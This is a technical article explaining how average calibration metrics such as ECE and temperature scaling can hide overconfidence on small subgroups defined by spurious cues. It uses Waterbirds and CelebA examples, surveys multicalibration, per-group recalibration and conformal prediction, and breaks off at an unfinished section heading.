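# Average calibration and subgroup calibration when spurious correlations break

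## Calibration, spurious cues and how an average hides a failing group

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events occur. Meteorologists studied it long before machine learning researchers did. If a rain forecast is calibrated, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain. The same test applies to a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes and gives a probability for its answer. A hospital that sends a classifier's uncertain diagnoses to a doctor, or a website that removes comments above some probability of being abusive, depends on those probabilities being right.

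The usual calibration test compares probabilities with frequencies over a whole population. A classifier can pass it and still assign probabilities that are far too high for a small part of that population. This can happen when it has learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising a bird by the scenery behind it. The classifier is then right slightly more often than its probabilities imply on most pictures, where the shortcut works, and much less often on the few where the scenery suggests the wrong bird. These errors can cancel exactly when averaged over all the pictures.

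### Confidence, calibration and temperature scaling

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: the probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all the classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, defined perfect calibration as

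P(the prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The classifier is overconfident at that level if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

Many other definitions exist. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, report that they tried to list them all and gave up. Their starting point is the weather forecaster's version, for an outcome Y that is either 0 or 1 and a predicted probability f(X):

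E[Y | f(X) = γ] = γ, for every value γ that the predictor gives.

This version concerns the probability of one fixed outcome, such as "the bird is a waterbird", whereas confidence concerns whichever label the classifier chose. The distinction matters little over a whole population, but it becomes important once the population is divided by label.

No finite test set contains enough cases at each exact value of p, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

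ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where n is the number of test cases, |Bₘ| is the number that fall in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that the classifier got right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. The absolute value in the formula applies to the bin as a whole, after the averaging, and so overconfidence on some cases can offset underconfidence on others in the same bin. Finer bins do not cure this. The definition of perfect calibration also groups cases by confidence alone, and the offsetting would remain with unlimited data and bins of no width at all.

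When Guo and colleagues measured the networks of 2017 they found most of them overconfident, typically with an ECE of 4 to 10%. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which replaces softmax(z) with softmax(z/T), where the temperature T is a single positive number for all inputs and all classes. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards one another and lowers confidence; a temperature below 1 raises it; T = 1 leaves everything as it was. To choose T, one takes data that the network did not train on and minimises the negative log-likelihood,

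L(T) = −Σᵢ log p_T(yᵢ | xᵢ),

in which p_T(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the rescaled probability of the true label of case i. This loss grows steeply when the true label gets a low probability, so it punishes confident errors.

Dividing all the scores by one positive number keeps their order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% while its error rate stayed at 27.83%. The method has one parameter, needs no retraining and takes a fraction of a second to compute. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed correction of its kind. Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution.

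### Spurious cues and the groups they create

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label can change elsewhere. The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other birds "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure performance on them.

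A standard image network, trained in the ordinary way, classified every training image correctly, including the 56, but it learned nothing from the exceptions that carried over to new ones. Its accuracy on new images averaged 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training set, and was 60.0% on the worst group.

A simulation by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, helps to explain this. They generated 3,000 training points with a genuine but noisy signal and a much cleaner cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. Even with extra weight on the rare cases in training, models large enough to fit every point had a worst-group error of about 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model. When they replaced the cue with noise, increasing model size no longer raised the worst-group error. They argue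 that a large model can reach zero training error in many ways, and that relying on the cue leaves the fewest points to memorise.

Guo and colleagues observed a related source of high confidence. A network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Together, these results suggest that confident errors arise because, once the network has memorised the few exceptions in its training data, it makes no training mistakes that would hold its confidence down when it sees a new waterbird in a forest.

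Two other datasets recur in this literature. In the CelebA task, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair and the cue is gender; only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Civil Comments is a collection of online comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic", in which mentioning an identity, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, acts as a cue for toxicity. *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, reports that an ordinary classifier labelled 92.2% of these comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% in the worst group. The problem also appears in newer and larger models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language-model agents that saw a certain formatting tag in training alongside factual questions, which they typically answered by web search. When the researchers attached the tag to a mathematics question, the agent searched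 the web when the task called for running code.

The literature often uses "group" for two different ways of dividing a dataset by its cue. An attribute group contains all cases that share a value of the cue, such as all images with a water background. A label-cue group contains all cases that share both a label and a value of the cue, such as waterbirds on land. Two labels and two backgrounds give two attribute groups and four label-cue groups. The conflicting group contains all cases in which the cue points to the wrong label, which in Waterbirds are the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water.

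Attribute groups and label-cue groups differ in practice once the classifier is in use. An attribute group depends only on a cue in the input, such as a forest in a photograph or a mention of Muslims in a comment, so developers can assign a new example to one if they know which cue to look for. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that the cue is hard to identify without group labels. A label-cue group also depends on the label, which the classifier has to predict. Developers can therefore use label-cue groups in training and testing, where the labels are known, but cannot assign a new example to one.

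Methods that return a set of possible labels can partly avoid this problem. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, test each candidate label against the threshold for the group the example would belong to if that label were correct. For a bird in a forest, they use the threshold for waterbirds on land to decide whether to include "waterbird", and the threshold for landbirds on land to decide whether to include "landbird". This works because the procedure judges each label separately. Calibrating a single confidence value by group would require choosing one group, and that choice again depends on the unknown label.

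Some training methods also use these groups. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores them and minimises the average loss over all training examples. Group-robust training gives extra weight to groups with high loss or few examples. Its best-known form, Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest.

### A worked example: 1,000 images

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images as waterbird or landbird, with a confidence of 0.93 on every image. The background agrees with the label in 950 images, and the classifier is right on 96% of them. The background conflicts with the label in the other 50, and the classifier is right on 36% of those.

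| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with label | 950 | 912 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Cue conflicts with label | 50 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.93 | +0.57 |
| All images | 1,000 | 930 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |

With 15 equal bins, all 1,000 images fall in the bin from 0.867 to 0.933. Accuracy and average confidence in that bin are both 0.93, so the ECE is zero. Yet the classifier is overconfident by 0.57 on the conflicting group, which makes up 5% of the images and accounts for 32 of the 70 errors. A rule that sends every case with confidence below 0.9 to a human would send none of these errors.

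The cancellation follows a simple identity. Let π be the share of conflicting cases, and let a₁ and a₀ be the accuracies on the agreeing and the conflicting group. If every case gets a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, then

overconfidence on the conflicting group = (1 − π)(a₁ − a₀) = 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57,

while the agreeing group is underconfident by π(a₁ − a₀) = 0.03. A rarer conflicting group therefore has a larger gap, up to the full difference in accuracy, and at the same time a smaller weight in any average. Octadion and colleagues prove an identity of the same form for prediction sets, where a single threshold for all groups replaces the single confidence. In one of their Waterbirds experiments the sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images, close to the target of 90%, and for 51% of waterbirds on land. These figures are coverage rates, which differ from calibration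 errors, but the arithmetic that hides the shortfall is the same.

Temperature scaling cannot help here. A confidence of 0.93 with two classes means that the two logits differ by d = ln(0.93/0.07) ≈ 2.59. At temperature T the confidence becomes q = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), the same for every image. If the held-out data have the composition of the table, the 930 correct predictions each add −ln q to the loss and the 70 wrong ones each add −ln(1 − q):

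L = −930 ln q − 70 ln(1 − q).

The minimum is where 930/q = 70/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.93 and so T = 1. Guo and colleagues show in their supplement that, at the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average of all the logits weighted by their rescaled probabilities. With logits of d and 0, this means 0.93d = qd, so q is again 0.93.

So the procedure leaves the classifier unchanged. The two groups need corrections in opposite directions. A temperature fitted to the agreeing images alone would be about 0.81, which would raise confidence to 0.96. For the conflicting images alone, no finite temperature is best, because accuracy is 0.36 and, with two classes, confidence in the predicted label cannot fall below 0.5. A more flexible correction would do no better if its only input were the confidence score. Every image has the same score, so the correction would give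 them all the same new value, and the best single value is the one they already have.

The constant confidence of 0.93 keeps the sums short, but the errors can also cancel when confidence varies, as it does in real classifiers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, generated 10,000 points in three clusters with varying confidence. They set the true log-odds of the outcome one unit below the model's in one cluster, one unit above in another, and equal to the model's in the third. The model looked nearly calibrated when they plotted accuracy against confidence for all the points together, but separate plots for the clusters showed large errors in both directions. They also tested twelve language models on four benchmarks and found similar variation between kinds of input, although some models were off by much the same amount on all of them.

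A fitted temperature of 1 has also occurred with a real classifier. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a classifier on Civil Comments. It had an overall ECE of 0.013 and a best temperature of 1.0, but its ECE was higher in every identity group than on comments that mention no identity.

### What calibration can mean inside a label-cue group

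Checking calibration separately for each background may not expose the fault in the example, depending on how the images divide. Suppose there are 475 waterbirds on water, 25 waterbirds on land, 475 landbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water, with the accuracies given in the table. The classifier then gets 456 + 9 = 465 of the 500 images with a water background right, or 93%, and its accuracy is the same on the land background. Both background groups are perfectly calibrated, and the overconfidence appears only in groups defined by both background and label.

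Confidence and accuracy are both well defined within a label-cue group. For the 25 waterbirds on land, average confidence is 0.93 and accuracy is 9/25, or 0.36, and the difference can reasonably be called overconfidence. Under the forecaster's definition, however, a classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a certain probability of "waterbird", that share really are waterbirds. The share is always 1 in a group of waterbirds and always 0 in a group of landbirds. For the waterbirds on land, the classifier gives a probability of 0.93 to the nine birds it recognises and 0.07 to the sixteen it mistakes for landbirds, but the true frequency is 1 in both cases. To be calibrated in this sense within all four groups, a classifier would have to assign probability 1 to the true label of every image, and so make no errors.

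This is why theories of subgroup calibration, as Derr and colleagues describe them, define groups by the input and not the label. A predictor that gives the correct probability for every possible input is calibrated in any such group, but it can be miscalibrated in a label-cue group, even by the looser standard of comparing confidence with accuracy. Suppose 100 photographs of birds over land are so blurred that nobody can tell them apart, and 70 show landbirds and 30 show waterbirds. The best possible forecast for each, given the blurred image, is "landbird" with confidence 0.7. If we then group the photographs by label, the classifier has an accuracy of 1 on the landbirds and looks underconfident by 0.3. On the waterbirds it has an accuracy of 0 and looks overconfident by 0.7.

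A gap in a label-cue group can therefore arise because the classifier relies on the cue even when the bird is clearly visible, or because the image is ambiguous until the label is known. The size of the gap alone is not enough to distinguish these causes. If the birds in the 1,000 images are clear enough for a person to identify, an accuracy of 0.36 on the conflicting images is evidence that the classifier relies on the cue. The same accuracy would be weaker evidence if the images were blurred.

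A classifier can also rely entirely on the cue and still be calibrated on average. In the evenly split example, a rule that predicts the label from the background alone is right on 950 of the 1,000 images, slightly more than the classifier. With its confidence set to 0.95, the rule is calibrated overall and for each background, but it is wrong on every image where the bird and background conflict. As long as the proportions stay at 95 to 5, the background remains this informative about the label. The objection to using it is that the proportions may change, or that errors on the rare cases are more harmful than other errors.

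### Four positions

Researchers and practitioners can respond to a failing group in four ways. The first is to rely on ordinary training and recalibration, on the view that these are usually enough and that a special remedy for groups is seldom worth the effort. The second is to fit a separate correction for each known group, which requires group labels in the held-out data and a way to assign new cases to groups. The third is to define a large class of possible groups by rules computed from the input, then adjust the predictions until they are calibrated in every one of those groups, a requirement called multicalibration. The fourth is to require calibration in several environments at once, meaning sources of data, such as different hospitals, in which the cue's link to the label differs. A classifier can then meet the requirement only by dropping the cue.

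## Position one: ordinary training and recalibration are usually enough

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss. If the network's probabilities are too high throughout some recognisable group, lowering them there would reduce the loss, so further training should tend to remove the error. On this view, a large calibration error in a group usually means that the model is too small or has not finished training. The first things to try are therefore a better model and ordinary recalibration.

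### From lower loss to calibrated groups

The argument applies to any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Squared error and negative log-likelihood are both proper losses. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) works out the argument for neural networks.

They consider a predictor f, which gives the probability that an outcome y is 1, and a rule c, which returns a number between −1 and 1 for each case. The rule can use both the input x and the prediction f(x). It might return 1 for forest photographs to which the predictor gives a probability near 0.9, and 0 for everything else, which makes those photographs a group. The quantity

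β = E[c(x, f(x)) × (y − f(x))]

is zero if the predictions in that group are right on average. If it is not zero, one can add βc to every prediction. Expanding the square gives the new loss:

L(f + βc) = L(f) − 2β² + β²E[c²] ≤ L(f) − β²,

because c² never exceeds 1. Trimming predictions that fall outside the range from 0 to 1 can only lower the loss further. Any group error that a rule can find is therefore also an opportunity to reduce the average loss.

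If f is a network of n units and c is a network of k units, then a network of ordinary design with n + k + 2 units can compute the corrected predictor. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so there are at most (k + 2)/α sizes at which adding k + 2 units can lower it by more than a small amount α. At every other size, a network whose loss is within ε of the best for that size has |β| ≤ √(α + ε) for every rule of k units. Such a network is approximately multicalibrated for all the groups that these rules can define, even if its predictions are far from the true probabilities.

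The worked example of 1,000 images shows this for a spurious cue. Its evenly split version has 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, with 25 of each on the conflicting background. Let y be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and suppose a rule c returns 1 for waterbirds on land, −1 for landbirds on water and 0 otherwise. For the 25 waterbirds on land, the errors y − f(x) add up to 9 × 0.07 + 16 × 0.93 = 15.51. The landbirds on water contribute the same amount, so β is 31.02/1,000, or about 0.031. The classifier's squared loss is 0.065. Adding βc lowers it by about 0.002, and adding 0.62c lowers it by at least 0.019. If the birds are clear enough for some rule to recognise the conflict, a classifier with this fault is therefore far from the lowest possible loss.

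The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues still had a fault of this kind. The argument concerns the average loss over the whole population, but training can only lower the loss on the training images. The network classified all of those images correctly, so a correction could barely lower its training loss. Błasiok and colleagues assume unlimited data and computing power, and they warn that their theorem is not a guarantee about the algorithms people use to train networks. They suggest that it may be more relevant when a model sees each training example only once, as most large language models do, because the training loss then tracks the loss on new data.

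The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. β is an average over all cases, so even if β is at most γ, the average error in a group that makes up a share π of the population can be as high as γ/π. To keep the error below 0.1 in a group with 5% of the cases, β must stay below 0.005, so α can be at most 0.000025. For rules of 100 units, the guarantee could then fail at about 4 million sizes, so the theorem doesn't rule out failure for any particular network smaller than that. Developers could avoid the bad sizes by adding a small penalty per unit to the loss and choosing the size that minimises the total.

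Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion under a stronger assumption. They compare a predictor's loss with L*, the loss of the best possible predictor, which knows the group as well as the input. With squared error, the average gap between prediction and observed frequency in group a is at most

2 √((L(f) − L*) / P(group a)).

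For a group with 5% of the cases, this bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only if the loss is within 0.000125 of the best possible. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training calibrates groups if the model class is rich enough, there are enough training examples, and the input roughly reveals the group. Their main experiment used logistic regression to predict which of 48,842 people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. At every score level, the observed frequencies for men and women agreed within the margin of error, as did those for the racial groups. Removing gender and race from the input made the scores only slightly less calibrated.

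Their results also distinguish attribute groups from label-cue groups. Liu and colleagues define "separation" as the requirement that cases with the same label have the same average score in every group. They prove that a predictor with nearly the lowest possible loss must violate separation if the label is more common in some groups than in others and the input leaves the label partly uncertain. In the evenly split example, waterbirds make up 95% of the images over water and 5% of those over land. If the photographs were blurred, the theory predicts that a nearly optimal predictor would be calibrated on each background but would give waterbirds on land a lower probability of "waterbird" than waterbirds on water.

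### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

When training leaves some error, the ordinary remedy is to fit a curve that turns scores into better probabilities. Temperature scaling is the simplest such curve. Platt scaling, for two classes, replaces a score s with

1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))),

and fits a and b to held-out data. Temperature scaling for two classes is the special case with b = 0; the extra term allows Platt scaling to raise or lower the probability of one class everywhere. Isotonic regression drops the fixed formula and fits whatever non-decreasing curve has the smallest squared error. Suppose 100 cases with scores near 0.6 turn out positive 50% of the time, and 100 cases with scores near 0.7 only 40% of the time. A non-decreasing curve cannot follow that dip, so isotonic regression gives all 200 cases a probability of 0.45.

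Like temperature scaling, both methods use only the score, so they cannot separate groups whose scores are equal. They can still reduce errors in many groups at once if the model errs in the same direction in all of them. Some of the language models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested erred in this way.

### More than 45,000 runs on real data

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this position in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They compared ordinary training alone, ordinary training followed by standard recalibration, and ordinary training followed by one of two families of algorithms that adjust predictions group by group. They ran the group-by-group algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text datasets, all with two classes.

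For each dataset, the researchers defined roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the cases. Their main measure was smoothed ECE, which averages over nearby predictions instead of sorting them into bins. They computed it within each group and reported the worst group's value, so a small group counted as much as a large one. They chose each method's settings on validation data and averaged the test results over several random splits.

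On the tabular data, models with good average calibration tended to have good group calibration too. On MEPS, a survey of healthcare use with about 11,000 records, a small neural network trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group error of 0.086. The better of the two group-by-group methods reduced this to 0.076, a difference well within the variation between splits. Models with poor average calibration improved more. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the input features as independent, the worst-group error fell from 0.287 to 0.104 with the better group-by-group method and to 0.122 with isotonic regression.

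The 0.104 may come from a new predictor built from scratch, in which case it is weak evidence about repairing naive Bayes. One of the algorithms has identical results on MEPS for all six kinds of model, which suggests that the selected setting used all the training data for group adjustments and none for training a model. The search allowed this option.

Some models with tolerable average calibration were also exceptions. On HMDA, a set of 114,000 mortgage applications, the group-by-group methods lowered the worst-group error from 0.092 to 0.065 for the neural network and from 0.101 to 0.040 for logistic regression, compared with only 0.087 for logistic regression with isotonic regression. But data held out for adjusting groups are not available for training, and on HMDA the setting with the best group calibration reduced the neural network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

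A baseline may perform poorly even when other methods fail to improve on it. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the MEPS experiment with a second list of groups, the neural network's worst-group error was 0.204, and neither group-by-group method reduced it. That list included a group of 124 people, about 25 of whom would be in the test set, so chance may have strongly affected the figure.

Group adjustments helped more on images and text. The table gives the worst-group smoothed ECE for six networks. The CelebA task is again to recognise blond hair. Camelyon17 contains small images of lymph node tissue that may include a tumour, and Amazon Polarity contains positive and negative product reviews. The last column gives the better result from the two families of group-by-group methods.

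| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Group-by-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, vision transformer | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Camelyon17, DenseNet-121 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.018 |
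| Civil Comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Amazon Polarity, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

In four of the six cases, the group-by-group methods at least halved the worst-group error. Isotonic regression also lowered it in four cases, usually by less, but did better than the group-by-group methods on Civil Comments. It needs no tuning, whereas tuning the group-by-group methods took one to two hours per tabular model and considerably longer for these networks. Hansen and colleagues therefore advise developers to try ordinary recalibration first and check whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

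The check matters because average calibration can improve while the worst group's gets worse. For the ResNet-50 on CelebA, isotonic regression reduced the overall smoothed ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 but raised the worst group's from 0.028 to 0.051. Part of the rise may be due to the smaller training set, since accuracy also fell by about one percentage point.

These results support the first position for tabular data, though HMDA is a reason for caution. For images and text, they support only the weaker claim that most of the errors were already below 0.08 and that methods needing little compute often reduced them. The largest of these networks had about 90 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, so the study gives little direct evidence about those models.

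### The groups that Hansen and colleagues left out

None of the groups in the study is a conflicting group, because none combines an attribute with the label, as "blond men" would. For CelebA, Hansen and colleagues used attributes such as "male", "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat"; for Civil Comments, mentions of identities such as "Muslim" and "Black"; and for Camelyon17, the hospital and the slide each image came from. They note that spurious correlations make the CelebA task difficult for certain label-dependent groups, but do not report calibration for those groups. Calibrating groups that depend on the model's errors could require a perfect predictor, which gave them a reason to leave those groups out.

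The omission makes a large difference on CelebA. The "male" group has 84,434 images, and 2.1% of them show blond hair. A classifier that gave every man a zero probability of being blond would be wrong about every blond man with complete confidence. But its calibration error in the "male" group would be about 0.021, lower than every CelebA figure in the table. Worst-group errors of this size therefore cannot rule out the failure that a spurious cue causes.

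The test data also came from the same distribution as the training data. Hansen and colleagues shuffled together the predefined training and test sets of Camelyon17 and Civil Comments, then drew new ones. In the WILDS version of Camelyon17, the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, which tests whether a classifier has relied on peculiarities of the hospitals it has seen. After shuffling, every hospital can appear in both sets, and a classifier that relies on such peculiarities may keep its calibration. The theoretical results each concern the loss under one fixed distribution, so neither they nor these experiments show what happens to a classifier that relies on the background when the proportions change.

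### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work disputes the first position even for ordinary attribute groups. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* that ordinary training is often not enough. They adjusted predictions with small decision trees that split on the original prediction and on group membership. On Civil Comments, where they also used a DistilBERT model, the worst-group smoothed ECE fell from 0.119 to 0.025. It fell from 0.291 to 0.089 for classifying skin lesions, and from 0.282 to 0.087 for predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000.

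Some of the starting models in these experiments were weak. The tabular models were linear, and the theory's guarantees are weakest for linear models. On the skin lesions, the network's squared loss was 0.226, close to the 0.25 that results from giving every case a probability of one half, and the adjustment reduced it to 0.148. This fits the argument that group errors are a sign of avoidable loss, but it also shows that a trained network can still have a lot of avoidable loss. Jin and colleagues did not include Platt scaling or isotonic regression in their comparison, so their results are stronger evidence against relying on training alone than against combining it with recalibration.

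The choice of measure affects how often ordinary training looks sufficient. Theoretical work usually weights a group's error by the group's size, so a small group can be poorly calibrated and still have a small weighted error. For example, a group with 5% of the cases and a gap of 0.57 has a weighted error below 0.03. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out this problem and therefore also reports the worst group's unweighted error. When Jin and colleagues predicted commuting times on real data, the original model was already about as good as the adjusted ones by the weighted measure. But by the unweighted measure, their adjustment reduced the worst group's error from 0.072 to 0.032.

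Experience in industry also weighs against the claim that remedies for groups are seldom worth the effort. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of production models. It reports that the method often improves other performance measures too, as one would expect from the argument from loss when ordinary training has not reached the lowest achievable loss.

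## Position two: recalibrate each known group separately

If one correction does not work for groups that err in different directions, developers can fit a separate correction for each group. They divide the held-out data by a known attribute, such as sex or hospital, and fit a temperature or a curve to each part. Each group needs enough held-out cases to fit its correction. Each new case then gets the correction for its group.

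### One temperature per group

*Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) calls the simplest version dual temperature scaling. For two groups, it replaces softmax(z/T) with softmax(z/Tₐ), where a is the case's group. Each temperature minimises the negative log-likelihood on its own group's held-out cases. At test time, the program looks up the case's group and uses that group's temperature. As with a single temperature, the predicted labels stay the same.

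They were interested in fairness. If a model is calibrated within a group, its average probability for each label equals that label's frequency in the group. Suppose 20% of the women and 70% of the men in a dataset of doctors and nurses are doctors. A model whose average predicted probability of being a doctor is 15% for women and 80% for men exaggerates the difference. A model calibrated for each sex would average 20% and 70%, matching the true difference.

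The gains were small. On seven tabular datasets with 452 to 5,278 records, the two temperatures reduced a small neural network's ECE by 0.25% to 2.29% of its value, and the fairness measure improved on four. Brahmbhatt and colleagues compared the result with an uncorrected network, not one with a single temperature, so the figures don't show what the second temperature added. The smallest dataset left only about 56 people for fitting both temperatures.

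Separate temperatures can help much more when the known groups differ in how overconfident the model is. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, tested this on microscope images of cells, treating each experiment that produced images as a group. For one network, the average ECE within an experiment was 26.2% before correction and 9.8% with one temperature fitted to the pooled data. They then fitted a temperature to each experiment and trained a linear regression to predict it from the network's internal features, so that a new image needed no group label. This reduced the average ECE to 2.9%. The benefit was smaller for photographs of landmarks, where the average ECE was 11.6% with one temperature and 9.9% with their method.

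Known groups are not always the ones that need different corrections. *MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) studied networks that learn new classes in successive batches and get worse at the old ones, with confidence and accuracy changing at different rates. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were split into ten batches. A single temperature from the best earlier method gave an average ECE of 6.03%, and a separate temperature for each true batch gave 5.91%, a difference well within the variation between runs. When a small network used the classifier's scores to sort the images into two groups, the average fell to 4.49%.

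### Two limits in the 1,000-image example

Suppose developers know which of the 1,000 bird images are conflicting. Fitting a separate temperature to each group corrects the model's confidence on the 950 agreeing images, but it cannot fully correct the 50 conflicting ones. The model's accuracy on those is 0.36, and its confidence in a two-class prediction cannot fall below 0.5, so overconfidence in that group drops from 0.57 to no less than 0.14. With K classes the minimum confidence is 1/K, so with ten classes it would be 0.1, which is low enough to match this accuracy.

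Accuracies this low occur with real classifiers. Octadion and colleagues trained classifiers in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair in CelebA, using several pretrained networks. With three of these networks, accuracy on the worst group was 0.42, 0.26 and 0.20. At 0.20, even an infinite temperature would leave the group overconfident by 0.30.

Using smaller groups does not remove the floor. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) went as far as predicting a separate temperature for each input. They point out that when a prediction is wrong, a temperature can at best flatten the probabilities, because it cannot change the predicted label.

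A correction that could change the label would avoid the floor, since the other label is right for 64% of the conflicting images. However, anyone who knows that an image is conflicting and can see its background also knows the label, because a conflicting image with a land background must show a waterbird. They would not need the classifier, which suggests why conflicting images are hard to recognise.

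Grouping the images by background is more realistic for developers. In the evenly split version of the example, however, the model is already calibrated at 0.93 on each background, so both temperatures are 1 and the conflicting images remain overconfident by 0.57.

An uneven split of the conflicting images between backgrounds would help little. If 40 of the 50 conflicting images were over land and 10 over water, with 500 images on each background, accuracy would be 0.912 over land and 0.948 over water. A separate temperature for each background would bring confidence to those values, but the conflicting images would still be overconfident by 0.55 over land and 0.59 over water.

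Platt scaling for each background would make matters worse. It corrects the probability of "waterbird", so it can treat the classifier's two predictions differently. In the evenly split example, the classifier predicts "landbird" for 28 of the images over water, of which 9 show landbirds and 19 show waterbirds. Platt scaling fitted to the images over water would give these 28 a probability of 19/28, or 0.68, of being waterbirds, changing their predicted label to "waterbird". Accuracy over water would rise from 0.93 to 0.95, but the classifier would now be wrong about every landbird there, with an average confidence of 0.86. The correction is sound for images over water as a whole, since 95% of them show waterbirds, but it relies even more on the background.

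### Conformal prediction: a threshold for each group

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label with a confidence. In this literature, "calibration" means setting a threshold so that the sets contain the true label at a chosen rate, called the coverage. Setting this threshold does not change the classifier's probabilities or its ECE.

The procedure uses a score s(x, y) that increases as label y fits input x less well, such as one minus the classifier's probability for y. Developers compute the score of the true label for each of n held-out cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally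 probable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the classifier is.

This guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide a failing group just as average calibration can. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed that coverage should be equal across protected groups and computed a separate threshold from each group's held-out cases. Exchangeability then guarantees

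P(the set contains Y | group = a) ≥ 1 − α, for every group a.

Romano and colleagues worked with numerical outcomes, for which the set is an interval. They argued that separate thresholds reveal a model's weaknesses, because if it predicts badly for a group, that group's intervals become wider, which should prompt the model's users to collect more data.

With a spurious cue, the choice of groups matters as much for prediction-set thresholds as it does for temperatures. In the 1,000-image example, if a label's score is one minus its probability, the true label scores 0.07 when the classifier is right and 0.93 when it is wrong. On each background, the true label scores 0.07 for 93% of images, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.07. Every set then contains only the predicted label, and the sets for conflicting images contain the true label only 36% of the time.

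Octadion and colleagues avoid this by testing each candidate label against the threshold of the group it implies. The threshold is 0.07 for agreeing images and 0.93 for conflicting ones. If a bird appears over land, "waterbird" always enters the set because it would make the image conflicting, while "landbird" enters only if the classifier predicted it. Over water, the labels are swapped. Coverage rises to 100% for conflicting images and is 96% for agreeing ones.

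The drawback is that 944 of the 1,000 sets contain both labels and so give no information about the bird. Only 18 of the 56 single-label sets are right. The example exaggerates this drawback because every image has the same confidence. When confidence varies, a threshold can separate clear images from doubtful ones.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

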